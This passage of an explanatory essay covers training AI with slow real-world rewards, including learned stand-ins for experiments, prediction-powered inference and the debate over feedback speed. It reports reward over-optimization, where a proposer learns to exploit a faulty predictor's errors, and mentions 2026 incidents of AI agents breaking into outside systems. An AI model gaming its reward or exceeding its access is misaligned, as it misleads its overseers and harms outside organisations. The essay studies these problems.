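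Finally, a laboratory might not need so many samples. When Li, Li and colleagues rebuilt SPICE for *WIST*, they trained for only 50 steps. At SPICE's batch size, that would be 51,200 answers, which would take about eight and a half months at Ginkgo's average rate. A model that is given its results in the prompt needs far fewer samples. In the dye experiment by Qin and colleagues, Claude matched each target within 23 attempts, each taking about five minutes. But its weights didn't change, so it would have to start again on the next problem.

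The comparison understates the gap in one respect, because protein synthesis is an unusually quick test. Testing a new diet, Wei's example of a check that takes years, would allow only a handful of training steps in a researcher's career.

### Replacing an experiment with a prediction

Developers can also replace most of the expensive checks with a learned stand-in, a model trained or prompted to predict their results. For example, a truthfulness model replaced live search in one factuality reward.

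Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used a stand-in for experiments in AI development. They trained a language model to propose changes to the design or training of much smaller language models, such as a change in how quickly the learning rate falls. To test a proposal, a developer trains the small model with the change and measures its error in predicting text. The gain is the reduction in that error compared with the same model without the change.

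Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such tests. At 45 hours of GPU time each, these would cost more than $16 million. That figure is based on one of the more expensive tests in the study. The 300 real tests they collected for comparison cost about $200 each, and at that price 25,600 tests would cost about $5 million.

Their method, LM2LM, works in four steps:

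1. Run 100 real tests and put the results in the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which serves as the stand-in.
2. Have the proposer, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, write groups of eight proposals. GPT-6 Sol predicts the gain from each one.
3. Train the proposer with these predictions as the main part of its reward. It loses reward for proposals that nobody could carry out or that repeat earlier ones, and gains a little for variety.
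4. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, run real tests of some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates highest, and add the results to its prompt.

The three corrections used 31, 38 and 31 real tests, which brought the total to 200. GPT-6 Sol made roughly 25,000 predictions over the 96 training steps. The paper's cost figures imply that each prediction cost 3 to 4 cents and each real test more than 5,000 times as much. Real tests and predictions together cost about $40,000, and training the proposer cost another $16,000.

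Lin and colleagues then ran real tests of each method's proposals on tasks not used in training. The table covers small models that write text one token at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the small model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
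| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained proposer did better than the model that had supplied most of its rewards. This is possible because predicting whether a proposal will work is a different task from proposing a good one, and because the rewards also drew on real results. The proposer also came first in tests on a second type of small model, which fills in masked text.

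Most of the trained proposer's lead in the table came from one family of small models, Qwen3. Without that family, its average gain was 4.4, compared with at most 3.1 for the other methods. On another family, NanoChat, its proposals were slightly harmful on average. The table's 60 test situations came from only seven tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 60 unrelated situations would. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues removed all Qwen3 data from training and tested on Qwen3. The trained proposer still had an average gain of 53.7, compared with 21.6 for the next best method, so its advantage on that family didn't depend on training on it.

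### What happened without corrections

Lin and colleagues write the proposer's true average score as the sum of two parts:

average true score = average predicted score + average prediction error

Training raises the predicted score without any information about the error in that prediction. This can lead to reward over-optimization, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiment with predicted test results.

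To see how serious the problem was, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer with a stand-in that kept its first 100 results throughout. Those results didn't cover one change to NanoChat, which altered how many tokens the model processed before each weight update. GPT-6 Sol predicted that this change would gain between 0.7 and 1.25 on the reward scale, but it actually lost about 1.46.

At the start, about 30% of the proposals for NanoChat included this change. Without corrections, the share reached 79% by step 64. With corrections, it rose to 45% at step 24. But the first correction had tested seven of these proposals, and five had made NanoChat worse. With those results in its prompt, GPT-6 Sol predicted a loss of 1.66, and the share fell to 8% by step 64.

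The stand-in also got worse at ranking proposals in general. The uncorrected version put two proposals in the right order 72% of the time at step 16, but only 37% of the time at step 128, which is below chance. The corrected version was right 61% of the time at step 128. Part of that difference could arise because the two proposers wrote different proposals. Lin and colleagues therefore scored one set of proposals from step 96 with both the original and the updated results. Accuracy was 46% with the original results and 61% with the updated ones.

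An accuracy of 61% is still low. At the steps Lin and colleagues report, 30–36% of the proposals that the corrected stand-in favoured were really below their group's average. Training can tolerate many such errors if they are mostly random.

The choice of proposals to test made a large difference. When Lin and colleagues tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. The random tests missed the harmful NanoChat change in the first correction, and that change peaked at 80% of proposals. They also added a misleading result, in which a change to how a small model called OLMo processes text reduced its error by 1.43% on a training task. GPT-6 Sol began to rate this change highly. In the final tests, the change appeared in 53% of the proposals for OLMo and did harm on average. Testing it on a second OLMo task might have exposed the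 problem.

Lin and colleagues' corrections tested only about one proposal in 250, but each real result changed the stand-in, which then lowered its scores for all similar proposals. These results seem to conflict with those of Egashira and colleagues, who found that using a perfect checker on every tenth step only delayed the damage from a faulty one. In that study, however, the faulty checker stayed the same between accurate checks.

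Lin and colleagues describe another method, WMRL, which fits a curve to real results and uses it to rescale the predictions. Because the curve never reverses the order of two predictions, it can fix a stand-in that exaggerates every gain, but not one that ranks a harmful change above a useful one.

### Estimating true performance from a few real checks

A small number of real checks can also show whether a model is really improving. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them with many cheap predictions:

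estimate = average prediction + average of (real result − prediction)

The first average covers a large sample of the model's proposals. The second covers a small random sample that also received real tests, and it estimates the average prediction error in Lin and colleagues' equation. If the stand-in predicts an average gain of 12, and real results average 5 below the predictions, the estimate is 7.

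The standard error of this estimate is:

√(e²/n + s²/N)

Here n is the number of real tests, N is the number of predictions, e is the standard deviation of the prediction errors, and s is the standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to measure the average gain, and each real test costs $200 while each prediction costs 4 cents. The standard deviation is 10 for real gains, 8 for predictions and 6 for prediction errors.

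| Plan | Real tests | Predictions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only real tests | 50 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Both | 49 | 5,000 | 0.86 |
| Only predictions | 0 | 250,000 | 0.02, plus an unknown bias |

Replacing one real test with 5,000 predictions costs the same and reduces the standard error by 39%. Reaching that precision with real tests alone would take 134 tests and cost almost $27,000. The plan with only predictions looks the most precise, but if the stand-in is wrong by 5 points on average, the estimate will be too.

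The benefit depends on the quality of the predictions. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 12, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 1.72, which is higher than it would be without the stand-in. Later versions of the method therefore give the predictions a weight that falls toward zero when they are uninformative.

The real tests used to measure progress must also be a random sample. For their corrections, Lin and colleagues tested the highest-rated proposals, which are more likely to be overrated than the rest, so the average error among them would make the stand-in look worse than it is overall. A developer would therefore need to test some top-rated proposals to correct the stand-in and some random ones to measure progress.

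The estimate is most useful for deciding when to stop training. It doesn't fix the reward, because a correction that is the same for every score cancels out of the advantages. The correction has to differ between kinds of proposal to change what the model learns, as it did when GPT-6 Sol learned that one NanoChat change was harmful.

### Cheap tests first, expensive tests later

When the aim is to find one good design rather than to measure an average, multi-fidelity search combines several checks of the same thing, from cheap and rough to expensive and accurate. The simplest version runs a cheap test on many candidates and an expensive test on only the best of them. More elaborate versions of Bayesian optimisation choose both the next candidate and the type of test based on the expected information gain per dollar.

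Suppose a simulation costs $1, an experiment costs $50 and the budget is $1,000. The table shows the chosen design's average quality, in standard deviations above a typical design. It assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the experiment makes no errors.

| Plan | Simulation correlates 0.7 with true quality | Simulation is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 20 experiments | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 simulations | 2.3 | 0 |
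| 500 simulations, then experiments on the best 10 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Combining the simulation with the ten experiments works best when the simulation is informative, but the experiments limit the damage even when it is useless. However, a correlation measured on ordinary designs may overstate the simulation's accuracy for the top-scoring designs, which may have scored well because of the simulation's faults, as Brenner and colleagues' floating solar panels did.

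The Ginkgo study used a form of this approach, retesting some of the best mixtures from its 384-well plates in tubes and in plates with 96 larger wells. Mixture F made three times as much protein as mixture A in the 96-well plates (2.00 grams per litre compared with 0.66), but A made 11% more than F in the tubes. If Ginkgo had promoted only the mixtures that made the most protein in the 96-well plates, it would have missed the one with the lowest cost per gram in tubes.

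Smith and colleagues reduced this risk in the fourth round by grouping the best mixtures by ingredient and retesting a varied selection. This leaves out some mixtures with the highest early scores, in case the cheap test is wrong about a whole type of mixture.

AI developers face a similar problem when they test ideas on small models and short training runs. Lin and colleagues' list of possible changes includes one to how low the learning rate falls by the end of training. According to that entry, the benefit should grow with the length of training, so a short run would underestimate it. In earlier tests the change helped in all 15 runs on OLMo models but in only 1 of 8 on another family, Marin, whose standard settings already reduced the rate to zero. A test on Marin would therefore have been a poor guide to OLMo.

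### Does the real world set a speed limit?

The importance of delay is part of a wider dispute about the future of AI. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect AI to surpass human ability by learning from real-world feedback. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the supply of useful human data is running out and that human judgment limits what a model can learn. An expert who rates a plan before anyone tries it will mark down a good idea they don't understand, whereas a reward based on the plan's effects isn't limited by the expert's understanding.

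They expect these rewards to be plentiful, and list exam results, heart rates, profits, energy use and carbon dioxide levels as possible sources. They also propose that an AI system should learn a model of the world, use it to predict the effects of its actions, and correct the model as results come in. LM2LM follows a similar plan on a small scale.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. It shows how far a model can go with a fast and reliable check, but it is weak evidence about slow checks. At the Ginkgo laboratory's rate, 100 million tests would take about 1,400 years. Some of the signals that Silver and Sutton list are also little help in judging any one decision. The level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, for example, depends on the actions of billions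 of people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because companies had to reorganise their work around it. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument implies that buying more chips can't speed up these changes.

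In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan agrees with Silver and Sutton that the era of learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. But a system can learn a job this way only where people let it do that job. People adopt a product, their use of it reveals its faults, developers fix those faults, and more people adopt it. Each round takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

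Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that an AI system couldn't remove these limits by improving itself, because many lie outside the system. For example, a better model doesn't make a patient's disease progress faster or a regulator meet more often.

The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but accepts their point that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. Its objection is mainly about the size of the eventual changes and does not settle how quickly a model can collect feedback.

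The answer to that narrower question varies by field. Cursor already has enough users to update a coding agent every five hours, so slow adoption hardly limits feedback there. In Lin and colleagues' study, a real test took less than two hours on average and needed only computers, so more chips would mean more feedback. Those tests were about improving language models. If such research speeds up, models could improve quickly even while researchers in medicine and manufacturing still have to wait for physical results. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger in those fields, and it applies more to the spread of AI through the economy than to progress inside AI companies.

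Speed can also conflict with safety, because live feedback often requires giving a model access to systems outside the developer's control. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems showed that such access is a safety risk.

Learned stand-ins reduce the delay that slow checks add to training, but don't eliminate it. Lin and colleagues needed 200 real tests instead of about 25,000, but training still had to pause three times for results to correct the stand-in. Three pauses would add two and a half days if each waited for a 20-hour reaction, and 15 years if each waited for a five-year clinical trial. A developer could skip the pauses, but the stand-in's errors would then grow unnoticed, as they did with NanoChat. Data from past trials can improve the stand-in's first predictions, but are least informative about the unfamiliar treatments that a model would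 learn to propose.
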